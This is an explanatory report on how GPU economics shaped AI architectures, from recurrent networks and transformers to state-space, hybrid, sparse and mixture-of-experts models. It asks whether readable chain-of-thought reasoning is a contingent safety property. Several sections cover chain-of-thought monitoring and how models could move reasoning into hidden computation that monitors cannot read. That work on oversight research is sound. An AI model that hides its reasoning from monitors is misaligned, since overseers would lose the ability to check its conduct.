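# Hardware economics and the safety properties of AI architectures

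## Background: chips, architectures and readable reasoning

An AI model's architecture is the basic design that determines which calculations it performs, in what order, and what information passes from one to the next. Two equally accurate architectures can differ greatly in running cost because available chips perform some calculations much faster than others. Hardware therefore influences which architectures researchers develop and which reach the market. It may also influence how well people can oversee AI, since some architectures leave more evidence of how they reach their outputs than others.

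Much of that evidence is currently text. The leading language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps in ordinary words. Developers check those steps for mistakes and misconduct, usually with the help of another model. Most of these systems descend from the transformer, an architecture that researchers introduced in 2017 for machine translation, not to make oversight easier. If the transformer spread because it suited the chips of its time, then other chips or other prices might one day favour a design that reasons without readable text. Readable reasoning would then be a contingent safety property, meaning a trait that helps oversight but that a system has only because of circumstances that could change.

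The subject reached the business press in September 2026. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covered reports that OpenAI had built its GPT-6 Astra model in a way that could make its reasoning harder to follow.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of stages called layers. Each layer mostly multiplies the vectors by large tables of numbers called weights. One run of the model from input to output is called a forward pass, and in a standard language model it produces one token. The software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again.

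Training sets the weights in two main stages. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token in a very large body of text and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.

A standard model has a fixed number of layers, so a single forward pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in a calculation. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the usual workaround to a scratchpad. The model writes down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input for the next step. The text that a model writes while working towards an answer is its chain of thought, or CoT. It serves as working memory for the model and as a record that people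 can read.

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions and outputs. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, uses a broad definition that also includes any other available evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) adopts a narrower one, which covers identifying particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. Under either definition, a model could in principle be monitorable without a chain of thought. But in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that saw its chain of thought, and longer chains were easier to monitor than short ones.

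*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), a paper with co-authors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, accepts that monitoring a model's chain of thought "allows some misbehavior to go unnoticed". It recommends investing in this monitoring anyway, alongside other safety methods, and warns that monitorability may be fragile. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says that technical and commercial pressures could close off this view of a model's reasoning. By December 2026, some testing supported the concern. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening. Hardware cost is one of several commercial pressures, and how much of the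 fragility it accounts for is an open question.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay from Google's research division, uses its title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. It is fairly easy to show that an idea suited the machines of its day, but much harder to show that it was no better than the alternatives, because nobody ran the alternatives on machines built for them.

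Hooker's main historical example is the neural network, the family of layered systems that includes the transformer. According to Hooker, researchers invented backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Deep convolutional networks, which later transformed image recognition, date from 1982. But the field did not accept deep networks as promising until about three decades after the main components existed.

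Hooker attributes much of the delay to the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in ordinary computers. A CPU can execute almost any sequence of instructions, but data must travel between the processor and memory along a single narrow channel. Neural networks depend on matrix multiplication, which repeats the same simple operation across very large tables of numbers. Training them on CPUs quickly used up the channel's capacity, making networks with many layers infeasible. Engineers built specialised AI machines in the 1980s, including the Connection Machine of 1985, but most were designed for the logic-based programming languages then dominant in AI and ran neural networks poorly.

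Graphics processing units, or GPUs, were developed for video games. They perform many simple operations at the same time, as drawing a picture requires. In the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on these chips. Hooker illustrates the gain over CPUs with two experiments. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to classify images of cats, and a year later another group solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

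The other case is capsule networks, an image-recognition architecture that lost out to convolutional networks despite being designed to fix some of their specific weaknesses, such as trouble with rotated objects. Capsule networks rely on unusual operations, including routing by agreement. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who found that these operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), because the makers of both have tuned them so heavily for matrix multiplication. Testing capsule networks at scale would therefore have cost far more per experiment than testing the conventional design.

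The capsule network case shows that departing from the standard operations raises costs, but not that capsule networks would have won on chips better suited to them. Hooker concedes that this kind of counterfactual is hard to model. The history of neural networks is stronger evidence that hardware can hold back a good idea, since they did succeed once suitable hardware appeared. But software for neural networks was also poor until the 2000s, and Hooker's view is that a breakthrough needs several conditions to hold together, so a single missing one can prevent it.

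Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, trace the same pattern in machine translation. Researchers had tried neural language models in translation systems by 2006, but the approach gained little ground for almost a decade. Meanwhile, shrinking a transistor no longer cut its power use in proportion, so chip makers turned to parallel designs to keep performance rising. GPUs became powerful enough to train translation networks end to end. Google Translate switched to neural networks in 2016, and research on the older statistical method faded quickly. Saphra and colleagues call GPUs the "winning ticket". They add that researchers can also influence chip design by writing algorithms for hardware that does not yet exist, which creates a market for it.

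Current products show that chip makers follow the incumbent architecture. When NVIDIA (2022), the dominant supplier of AI chips, announced its H100 GPU, the new features included a "transformer engine", a combination of circuitry and software for speeding up transformers in particular. Hooker estimated that a next-generation chip takes $30–80 million and two to three years to develop, and noted that the investment pays off only if the use lasts more than about three years. Chip companies therefore prefer to build for an architecture that already has customers. In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) argues that concentrating effort on what current machines can do speeds up progress there, but may also narrow the range of workable algorithms too early.

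Whatever the reason for the transformer's original success, then, its position has become easier to defend with each chip generation designed around it.

### What a GPU does quickly and what it does slowly

A GPU consists of many arithmetic units that read their data from a large, comparatively slow memory. The H100 has 132 processors, each with four "tensor cores" that do only matrix arithmetic. The chip also has 50 megabytes of fast cache, which is too small to hold the weights of a large model. The weights stay in 80 gigabytes of main memory, and the chip has to fetch them layer by layer for every forward pass.

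Every calculation on such a chip takes time to move data and time to do arithmetic. The chip can do both at once, so the slower one determines how long the calculation takes. Engineers predict which will be slower from the calculation's arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations done per byte moved from memory. To keep the arithmetic units busy rather than waiting for data, the intensity must be above the chip's break-even value, which is its peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth.

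NVIDIA advertises the H100 as performing 1,979 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI, with a bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second. *All About Rooflines*, in *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), an online textbook from Google DeepMind, notes that the advertised speed applies only to tables in which zeros follow a regular pattern that the chip can skip. For ordinary tables the peak is half as high, about 989 trillion. Dividing 989 by 3.35 gives 295, so an H100 needs roughly 300 operations per byte to stay busy. The same division works for other chips.

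| Chip | Peak 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | Break-even (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 125 | 0.90 | 139 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 312 | 2.04 | 153 |
| Google TPU v5e | 197 | 0.82 | 240 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |

From the V100 to the H100, the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips grew about eightfold and their memory bandwidth less than fourfold, which made it harder for any architecture that does little work on each byte to use the chip's full speed. The trend has since paused. *GPUs for LLMs*, a set of personal study notes by yashjayswal24, gives a break-even of 281 operations per byte for the newer B200.

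Whether a language model clears the bar depends mostly on how many tokens it processes together. Suppose a layer multiplies the vectors of B tokens, each D numbers long, by a table of D × F weights. The multiplication takes about 2BDF operations. At two bytes per number the chip moves 2BD bytes of input, 2DF bytes of weights and 2BF bytes of results. The arithmetic intensity is therefore

BDF / (BD + DF + BF)

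In a large model, D and F are in the many thousands. When B is much smaller than both, the weights account for most of the traffic, and the intensity is roughly B, the number of tokens in the batch.

A table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights occupies 134 million bytes, and an H100 needs about 40 microseconds to fetch it from memory. The arithmetic for a single token takes 0.14 microseconds, so the tensor cores are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. With about 300 tokens in the batch, the arithmetic also takes about 40 microseconds, so the extra tokens add almost nothing to the running time. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* shows the same effect for a smaller layer, whose intensity is 315 operations per byte with a batch of 512 and only 1 with a batch of 1.

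This calculation is the same whether the tokens belong to one text or to hundreds. A company that runs a chatbot can therefore combine many users' requests into one batch and fetch the weights once for all of them. A single conversation processed alone, producing one token per forward pass, would leave nearly all of the chip's computing capacity unused.

Even a program with high intensity uses a GPU poorly if its work cannot run in parallel. NVIDIA gives the example of a program that has a single thread (one sequence of instructions) and performs 16,000 operations on 16 bytes of data. Its intensity is 1,000, far above any break-even value in the table, but almost all of the GPU is unused because the operations run one after another. These figures are also upper bounds. Programs on an H100 usually reach 80–85 per cent of the advertised peak, according to How To Scale Your Model, and many fetch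 the same data more than once.

Hardware fit here means how fully an architecture uses the arithmetic and memory of the chips it runs on. An architecture fits a GPU well when it applies each weight it fetches to many tokens at once and when few of its steps have to wait for earlier ones. Recurrent networks, the leading language architecture before the transformer, fit poorly because they read text strictly one token at a time. The transformer fits better but is still limited by memory, and Yazdanbakhsh lists both memory capacity and memory bandwidth as critical bottlenecks for large language models.

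### Three claims that can fail separately

The thesis that readable reasoning is a by-product of hardware, and could disappear with it, combines three claims:

1. The transformer became the standard architecture because of its hardware fit.
2. Readable reasoning follows from that architecture.
3. A plausible change in hardware or its prices would remove readable reasoning.

Each claim could be false while the others are true, so a finding about chips, architectures or model behaviour has to be judged against the particular claim it bears on.

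The historical claim about hardware fit, in Hooker's strict sense, requires that the transformer did not win on merit. Testing this means comparing the transformer with its rivals while controlling for the effect of the chip. If the transformer also learned more from the same data and the same number of operations, chips better suited to its rivals would not alone bring them back. Merit and hardware fit are difficult to separate because a design that trains faster also gets more experiments, tuning and money, which improve it further.

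Readable reasoning may result from the architecture, but there are competing explanations. Models learn from text that people wrote, and that alone could incline them to reason in human language. Reinforcement learning can change what they write. OpenAI studied four influences on monitorability: architecture, pretraining, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. If readability depends mostly on training, reasoning might stay readable under a new architecture or become unreadable under an old one.

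The claim about future hardware is a forecast. Supporting it requires identifying a specific change, such as much cheaper memory bandwidth, and giving a reason to think developers would respond by moving reasoning out of text. There is a precedent in GPUs, which overturned a settled approach within a few years. But chip designers now tend to build around transformers, which makes a sudden reversal less likely than it was in 2010.

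Readable reasoning could also fade without any change in hardware, if developers find ways to do more hidden computation on the chips they already own. That would confirm the warnings about fragility but count against the idea that reasoning stays readable because of today's chips.

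## Why transformers replaced recurrent networks

Until 2017, the leading translation systems and language models were recurrent networks, most of them long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. The transformer displaced them within a few years. Whether this was a hardware lottery depends on whether the transformer was also the better design.

### One step per token

A recurrent network reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of it, the hidden state, which is a vector of fixed size. At each token it computes a new state from the old one:

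h_t = f(h_(t-1), x_t)

Here x_t is the vector for token t, h_t is the state after that token, and f is a learned function. Usually f multiplies the previous state and the input by tables of weights, then applies a nonlinear operation, such as squeezing every number into a fixed range. The chip cannot start on h_t until it has h_(t-1), so training on a text of T tokens takes T steps that must run one after another. Conventional training then goes through the same steps in reverse to work out how each weight contributed to the errors.

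A transformer keeps no running summary. In each layer it computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The attention mechanism compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and takes an average of their values, giving more weight to closer matches. For all positions together the formula is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. During training the whole text already exists, so the chip can compute every position at the same time. A mask blocks the later tokens, so that no position has access to the token it is supposed to predict. Only the layers have to follow one another, and their number does not depend on T. The advantage disappears when the model writes new text, because a transformer also produces that one token at a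 time.

A recurrent layer whose state holds 8,192 numbers has a weight table the size of the one in the earlier example, which an H100 needs 40 microseconds to fetch and 0.14 microseconds to apply to one vector. When the layer processes a single text of 4,096 tokens, the chip can multiply all the inputs by their weights in advance, but it must multiply the state one step at a time. The 4,096 steps take about 164 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent fetching the same table repeatedly. The arithmetic takes only 0.56 milliseconds, so the tensor cores are busy about 0.3 per cent of the time. A transformer layer can apply a table of that size to all 4,096 vectors after one fetch. This takes 0.56 milliseconds and keeps the tensor cores busy throughout. At this length, attention adds about as much arithmetic as one more table, but that also runs in parallel.

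Batching narrows the gap, since processing about 300 texts at once would fully use the chip. But those texts contain 1.2 million tokens, and conventional training stores the state at each one for the backward pass. The states for this one layer would take up 20 gigabytes, a quarter of the H100's memory.

A model also learns less per token when batches are very large. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the ideal batch for the largest models they could train was roughly 1–2 million tokens. If every chip has its own copy of the layer, a recurrent network would need that whole batch to keep one or two chips busy, while a transformer could spread it over thousands because each chip needs only about 300 tokens.

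Measurements from the period show a smaller penalty than this worst case. *TBD* (2018), a benchmark study of training on GPUs, found that two recurrent models used far less of the chip's arithmetic capacity than the other models, even with the largest batch that fitted in memory. *Echo* (2018) attributed much of the inefficiency to LSTMs' heavy memory use, which kept batches small. For models already trained, *SHARP* (2019) measured LSTMs running at 4–28 per cent of a high-end GPU's peak speed when processing 64 texts at a time.

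Better software could recover much of the loss. *Optimizing Performance of Recurrent Neural Networks on GPUs* (2016) described techniques that brought common recurrent networks close to a GPU's maximum throughput, and NVIDIA has since built them into its software library. *Single stream parallelization of generalized LSTM-like RNNs on a GPU* (2015) showed that utilisation rose with wider layers and more texts per batch. A wide recurrent network could therefore use a GPU fairly well on many short texts, but language models moved towards longer texts and more chips.

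### What the 2017 paper set out to improve

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* to address this problem. They wrote that recurrence "precludes parallelization within training examples", and that memory limits prevent larger batches from compensating when texts are long.

Vaswani and colleagues gave three reasons for preferring attention to recurrence, two of them about computation. For n tokens represented by vectors of length d, a recurrent layer needs on the order of n·d² operations in n sequential steps, whereas attention needs n²·d operations in a constant number of steps. Attention therefore needs fewer operations when n is smaller than d, as it was for the sentences in translation systems. The third reason concerns learning. In a recurrent network, a signal from the first token passes through every later update before it reaches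 the last, while attention connects any two tokens directly. They expected the shorter path to make long-range relationships easier to learn.

Hardware also influenced the choice of attention formula. An alternative, additive attention, requires a similar amount of computation in theory, and it worked better than plain dot products when the vectors were long. Vaswani and colleagues chose dot products anyway because highly optimised matrix-multiplication code could compute them much faster, and they added the division by √d to correct the problem with long vectors.

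"Attention Is All You Need" reports training transformers on a single machine with eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs. The base model took 12 hours to train, and the larger one took three and a half days. On a standard English-to-German translation test, the larger model scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. This was more than two points above the previous best.

The paper lists 2.3 × 10¹⁹ training operations for both the larger transformer and GNMT, Google's recurrent system, which scored 24.6. But both of the paper's transformer figures equal the training time multiplied by eight GPUs and a constant 9.5 trillion operations per second, so they count the time a chip spends waiting for data as if it were working. If the GNMT figure comes from the same method, the comparison shows that the transformer learned more per GPU-hour, but not whether it learned more per operation.

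### Recall and scaling with chip speed set aside

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same data, with texts of 1,024 tokens, and compared models that had the same number of weights, so speed did not affect the result. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a text as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. Extra context helped the transformers more, as one would expect from the argument about path length.

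*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared LSTMs and transformers at equal numbers of arithmetic operations, so that the LSTM was not penalized for leaving chips idle. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating the trend to 2017 training budgets gives a factor of about 77. Undoing four later refinements to the transformer barely changed how it scaled, so the advantage seems to have come from the original design.

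The factor of 77 is an extrapolation from small experiments. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million weights, and all the LSTMs had a single layer, which did better than two in these tests. Transformers have had years of tuning, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and they say better LSTM settings might shrink the gap.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an analysis of 230 published models, implies a smaller gain of about sevenfold, although Gundlach and colleagues cite a 60-fold gain from the same research. The paper suggests its figure may be an underestimate if the transformer is "a convenient vehicle through which to productively channel compute", an extra benefit that would come from how well it fits the hardware.

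The evidence on recall is firmer because part of it is a proof. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that stores what it has read in a fixed-size state cannot reliably copy a random text containing more information than the state can hold, however fast its chip. The paper also constructs a two-layer transformer that copies very long texts by finding where the last few tokens it output appear in the original and outputting the token that came next.

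In practice, fixed-state models fail well before they reach that limit. Jelassi and colleagues trained several models to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. Transformers needed a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. An LSTM did not learn the task, but it was also smaller, because larger LSTMs proved hard to train. They then gave already trained language models a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million weights beat a fixed-state model with 2.8 billion. Yet the fixed-state models had slightly better (lower) perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Comparing models on perplexity alone can therefore miss a large difference in recall.

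To recall earlier text, a transformer has to keep the keys and values of every token it has read, and the memory this takes led researchers back to recurrence. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, calculate that standard attention stores 512 megabytes per layer for a text of about 32,000 tokens. A modern recurrent layer in a model of the same size stores about one megabyte, however long the text is.

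### Recurrence without the wait

The newer recurrent designs drop the nonlinear operation between one state and the next. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) gives the simplest case, in which each state is a single number:

v_t = a_t·v_(t-1) + b_t

Suppose one step triples the state and adds 1, and the next doubles it and adds 5. Together they multiply the state by 6 and add 7, which is a step of the same form. The chip can compute this combined step before the state is available. It can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, merge the results in pairs, and continue until it has covered the whole text. This procedure, called a parallel scan, takes 12 rounds for 4,096 tokens instead of 4,096 steps, because 2¹² is 4,096. A nonlinear operation between the steps prevents the merging, because two such steps do not generally combine into one of the same form.

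State-space models use this kind of linear update, with vectors and matrices in place of single numbers:

h_t = A_t·h_(t-1) + B_t·x_t

Mamba, the best-known of them, computes A_t and B_t from the current token, so what it keeps and discards depends on that token. Nonlinear operations occur between layers but not between positions within a layer. According to *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), PyTorch, the most common programming framework for neural networks, has no general-purpose parallel scan, so Mamba's developers wrote their own GPU code for the scan.

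### What the linear update gives up

Serial depth is the number of steps in a calculation that must be done one after another. A calculation that fits into 12 rounds has a small serial depth, even if it is written as a sequence of 4,096 steps. The serial depth of a nonlinear recurrence can grow in proportion to the length of the text.

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) examined a limitation that state-space models share with transformers. In their test problem, five objects start in known positions, a text lists a series of swaps, and the model has to give the final arrangement. Following the variables in a computer program or the pieces in a chess game can require the same ability. They proved that fixed-depth circuits can imitate Mamba and its predecessor S4, as they can transformers, whatever the length of the input. If a widely held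 conjecture in complexity theory is true, no such model with a fixed number of layers can solve the problem for every sequence length. An ordinary recurrent network can do it with one layer, by updating the arrangement after every swap.

Experiments on a closely related problem were consistent with the proof. One recurrent layer was enough for every length tested, while transformers, S4 and Mamba all needed more layers as the sequences grew. Mamba is recurrent in form, but it has little advantage over a transformer on this kind of task.

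Merrill and colleagues considered two remedies. The first restores the nonlinear operation, which gives the layer the missing ability but rules out the standard scan. The second replaces the diagonal matrix, which scales each number separately, with a full matrix A_t that depends on the token. This also gives the layer the missing ability, and it can still use the scan. Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent layer, uses a version of the second remedy that needs less computation. With a small extension, its update can swap two parts of the state, which a diagonal matrix cannot do.

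| Layer | Rounds in sequence to train on 4,096 tokens | Stored memory of the text | Solves the shell game at any length with fixed depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4,096 | Fixed | Yes |
| Attention | A constant number | Grows with the text | No |
| Mamba | About 12 | Fixed | No |
| Gated DeltaNet, extended | About 12 | Fixed | Yes |

Gated DeltaNet shows that a linear update can be less limited than Mamba's. But its serial depth grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, a restriction shared by any design that trains in parallel. The Olmo Hybrid paper describes a trade-off between expressive power and parallelism. If an architecture could carry out every calculation that an ordinary computer finishes in a reasonable time, no chip could parallelise its training effectively over long texts, under another standard conjecture.

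### Training an LSTM in parallel

An experiment at Apple comes close to testing the hardware lottery explanation, which requires comparing transformers with recurrent networks that have been given the speed they lacked. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) treats the states of a nonlinear recurrent network as the unknowns in one large system of equations, h_t − f(h_(t-1), x_t) = 0 for every t, and solves it with Newton's method. The method guesses all the states at once, replaces f with a linear approximation around the guess, solves the linear version with a parallel scan, and repeats. It ran up to 665 times faster than computing the states in order.

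They then trained four models of about 7 billion parameters (the learned numbers, mostly weights) on the same data.

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 8.62 |
| Adapted LSTM | 9.16 |
| Adapted GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) | 9.19 |
| Transformer | 9.55 |

Once the old recurrent designs could train in parallel, they beat the transformer on this measure, which is hard to reconcile with the large deficit that Gundlach and colleagues measured. The most likely explanation is that the two groups tested very different LSTMs. Danieli and colleagues replaced the attention in a modern transformer with an LSTM and added components from Mamba. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM of the kind available in 2012, so some of its weakness may have come from the parts around the recurrence. The transformer still beat the adapted LSTM on some tests of common-sense reasoning.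 The main result is also a perplexity score, which is a poor measure of how well a model can look up a name in a long phone book.

The adapted networks were also simpler than standard LSTMs. Multiplying full matrices together in the scan would have taken too much computation, so Danieli and colleagues made the matrices acting on the state diagonal and left later layers to mix the numbers. Newton's method saves time only if it needs few repetitions, and here three were always enough. That suggests the trained networks made little use of their serial depth. If a network needed thousands of dependent steps, the method would probably need many more repetitions and lose its advantage.

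Current chips are another obstacle. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* reports that parallel Newton methods have rarely worked reliably with numbers shorter than 32 bits, but AI chips reach their advertised peak speeds with numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

### Hybrid models in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent attempts to bring back recurrence keep some attention. Hybrid models use linear recurrence in most layers to save memory and full attention in the rest to look things up. Developers released several large ones in 2025 and 2026, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, Moonshot's Kimi Linear, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey from September 2026, cites others, such as Falcon-H1 and Jet-Nemotron.

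The Olmo Hybrid study is the cleanest large comparison. Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, took Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, and replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. The replaced layers attended only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. They kept the model's size and training speed nearly the same and trained on up to 6 trillion tokens.

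The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer tokens. On a test of retrieval from texts of 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 to Olmo 3's 70.9 when both models used the same method of adapting to long texts, and 85.0 with a different method. It did slightly worse on a few tests, including one of programming. The two models trained at about the same speed, so a better fit to the hardware cannot explain the hybrid's advantage.

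It is less clear how much the recurrent layers can contribute. Merrill and colleagues proved that hybrids can solve problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone, such as tracking a variable as it changes and then using it to look up an entry in a long list. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) studied a different task, in which a model applies several functions in sequence. On that task, even exponentially more linear layers were a poor substitute for additional full-attention layers. The results are compatible because they concern different tasks and the positive one depends on the extended form of Gated DeltaNet. Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use the layer without that extension.

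In April 2026, Merrill and colleagues still saw no consensus that hybrids were worth the cost and risk of switching. Conversion could lower that barrier because it starts from an already trained transformer. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) treats choosing which layers keep full attention as the central problem, since replacing the wrong ones harms retrieval. A follow-up, *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (November 2026), also keeps full attention in some layers.

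### How far hardware decided the outcome

The transformer predicted later tokens better than an LSTM of equal size and learned more from each operation, and the limit on what a fixed-size state can copy would hold on any chip. It therefore did not beat the LSTM by winning a hardware lottery in Hooker's strict sense. Hardware fit probably explains why the change happened so quickly, and why the transformer rather than the LSTM received the next several years of tuning. The Apple results suggest that this tuning could account for a good deal of the measured gap, though it is hard to say how much.

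Hardware had a more decisive effect on nonlinear recurrence in general. Mamba and the hybrids depart from the transformer in different ways, but all of them keep parallel training along the length of the text. Even the Apple group revived the LSTM only by finding a way to train it in parallel. A chip that kept all its weights next to its arithmetic units would avoid the repeated fetches in the 4,096-token example, but it would still have to compute the states in order. The chips of the past decade have therefore favoured any design that avoids long chains of hidden, dependent steps during training, whether or not it uses attention. A model without such chains needs somewhere else to carry out long calculations.

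## Which sparse models chips reward, and what that does to interpretability

GPUs may have helped to keep AI reasoning in text by discouraging long chains of hidden steps, but they also discourage weight-sparse models, whose internal calculations could be easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at OpenAI with nearly every weight held at zero. Their calculations were much easier to trace, but they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar capability. If chips are the reason for the extra computation, the hardware lottery can suppress traits that help oversight as well as create them.

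### Scattered zeros, fixed patterns and experts

A weight of zero adds nothing to a sum, so a model with 90 per cent of its weights at zero should in principle need a tenth of the arithmetic. Whether a chip can make that saving depends on where the zeros are. In unstructured sparsity, training can leave them anywhere. In the table below, six of the 64 weights are not zero.

```
0 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 | 0 7 0 0
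0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0
5 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0
--------+--------
0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 2
0 4 0 0 | 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 | 6 0 0 0
```

A GPU's tensor cores multiply whole tiles of numbers rather than single numbers, and the chip copies each tile from memory as a solid block. Suppose a weight matrix has six nonzero weights and is divided into four tiles, each four weights by four. If every tile contains at least one nonzero weight, the chip has to process all four tiles and performs 64 multiplications to get six useful ones.

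NVIDIA's chips have circuitry for one fixed pattern, 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The H100's higher advertised speed assumes this pattern. The chip stores two of every four weights, along with their positions, and does half the multiplications. The table above happens to fit the pattern, so the chip does only 32 multiplications, and zeros beyond two in each group of four don't reduce that number.

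A mixture of experts (MoE) divides the weights into separate dense tables called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. If each tile above were an expert full of nonzero weights, and the model used only one for the current token, the chip would fetch that tile and leave the other three in memory.

| Arrangement of the 64 weights | Multiplications performed | Useful multiplications |
|---|---|---|
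| No zeros | 64 | 64 |
| Scattered zeros | 64 | 6 |
| Scattered zeros that fit the 2:4 pattern | 32 | 6 |
| Four experts, one in use | 16 | 16 |

Real tiles are much larger, which makes scattered zeros harder to exploit. When 90 per cent of the weights are zero at random positions, a tile of 64 by 64 weights has almost no chance of being all zeros. Even with one nonzero weight in 1,000, as in OpenAI's sparsest models, about 98 per cent of such tiles would contain at least one.

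A program can instead pick out the nonzero weights and multiply them on the GPU's general-purpose units. Gao and colleagues put the speed of those units at about 60 trillion operations per second on an H100, against 989 trillion for the tensor cores. When 90 per cent of the weights are zero, the general-purpose units do a tenth of the arithmetic but run about 16 times more slowly, so the calculation takes longer than multiplying every weight, including the zeros, on the tensor cores. On these figures the general-purpose units should be faster once fewer than 6 per cent of the weights are nonzero, but in practice the OpenAI team found them faster only below 1 per cent.

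Sparse layers can run faster when their nonzero weights are grouped into blocks. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) tested a layer of a small Llama model that combined a compact dense component with a table in which 5 per cent of the weights were nonzero. When the nonzero weights were scattered, the layer ran slower than the ordinary dense version. With the weights in blocks of 16 by 16 and custom software, it ran 1.49 times as fast as the dense version, and with blocks of 64 by 64, it ran 2.33 times as fast.

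Zeros can also occur in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. These are easier to exploit, because a zero activation lets the chip skip every weight that would have multiplied it. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Sakana AI and NVIDIA, describes training models with over 99 per cent zero activations inside their feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. This had little effect on performance. Specialised GPU software made the models up to 20.5 per cent faster to run and 21.9 per cent faster to train. The gain is modest partly because each feed-forward layer in these models has three tables of weights, and the chip must apply the first in full to determine which activations are zero.

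### How mixture of experts became standard

Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published the modern form of MoE in January 2017, a few months before the transformer, and used it between LSTM layers. In today's models, the experts replace a single large feed-forward layer. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few that score highest, and sums their outputs, weighted by those scores.

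Google applied the method to transformers in 2020 and 2021, and within a few years most of the largest models with public weights used it. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, has about a trillion and uses about 32 billion. In almost every layer, its router picks 8 of 384 experts for each token. A dense model of the same size would do about 30 times as much arithmetic per token.

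Mixture-of-experts models use chips efficiently only when they have many tokens to process. Each expert is an ordinary dense table, so it needs the usual 300 or so tokens at a time to keep an H100 busy. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each expert in Kimi K2.5 receives one token in 48, so the batch has to contain about 14,400 tokens. Training batches are far larger. A company with many simultaneous users may also fill such a batch, but one person running the model alone cannot.

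Idle experts must also stay in memory. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights would fill the main memory of 25 H100s. Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim (2026) say in *Hyperloop Transformers* that MoE is viable in the cloud because memory is relatively abundant there, whereas a modern smartphone typically has 8 to 16 gigabytes. MoE therefore suits data centres, where the leading developers run their models.

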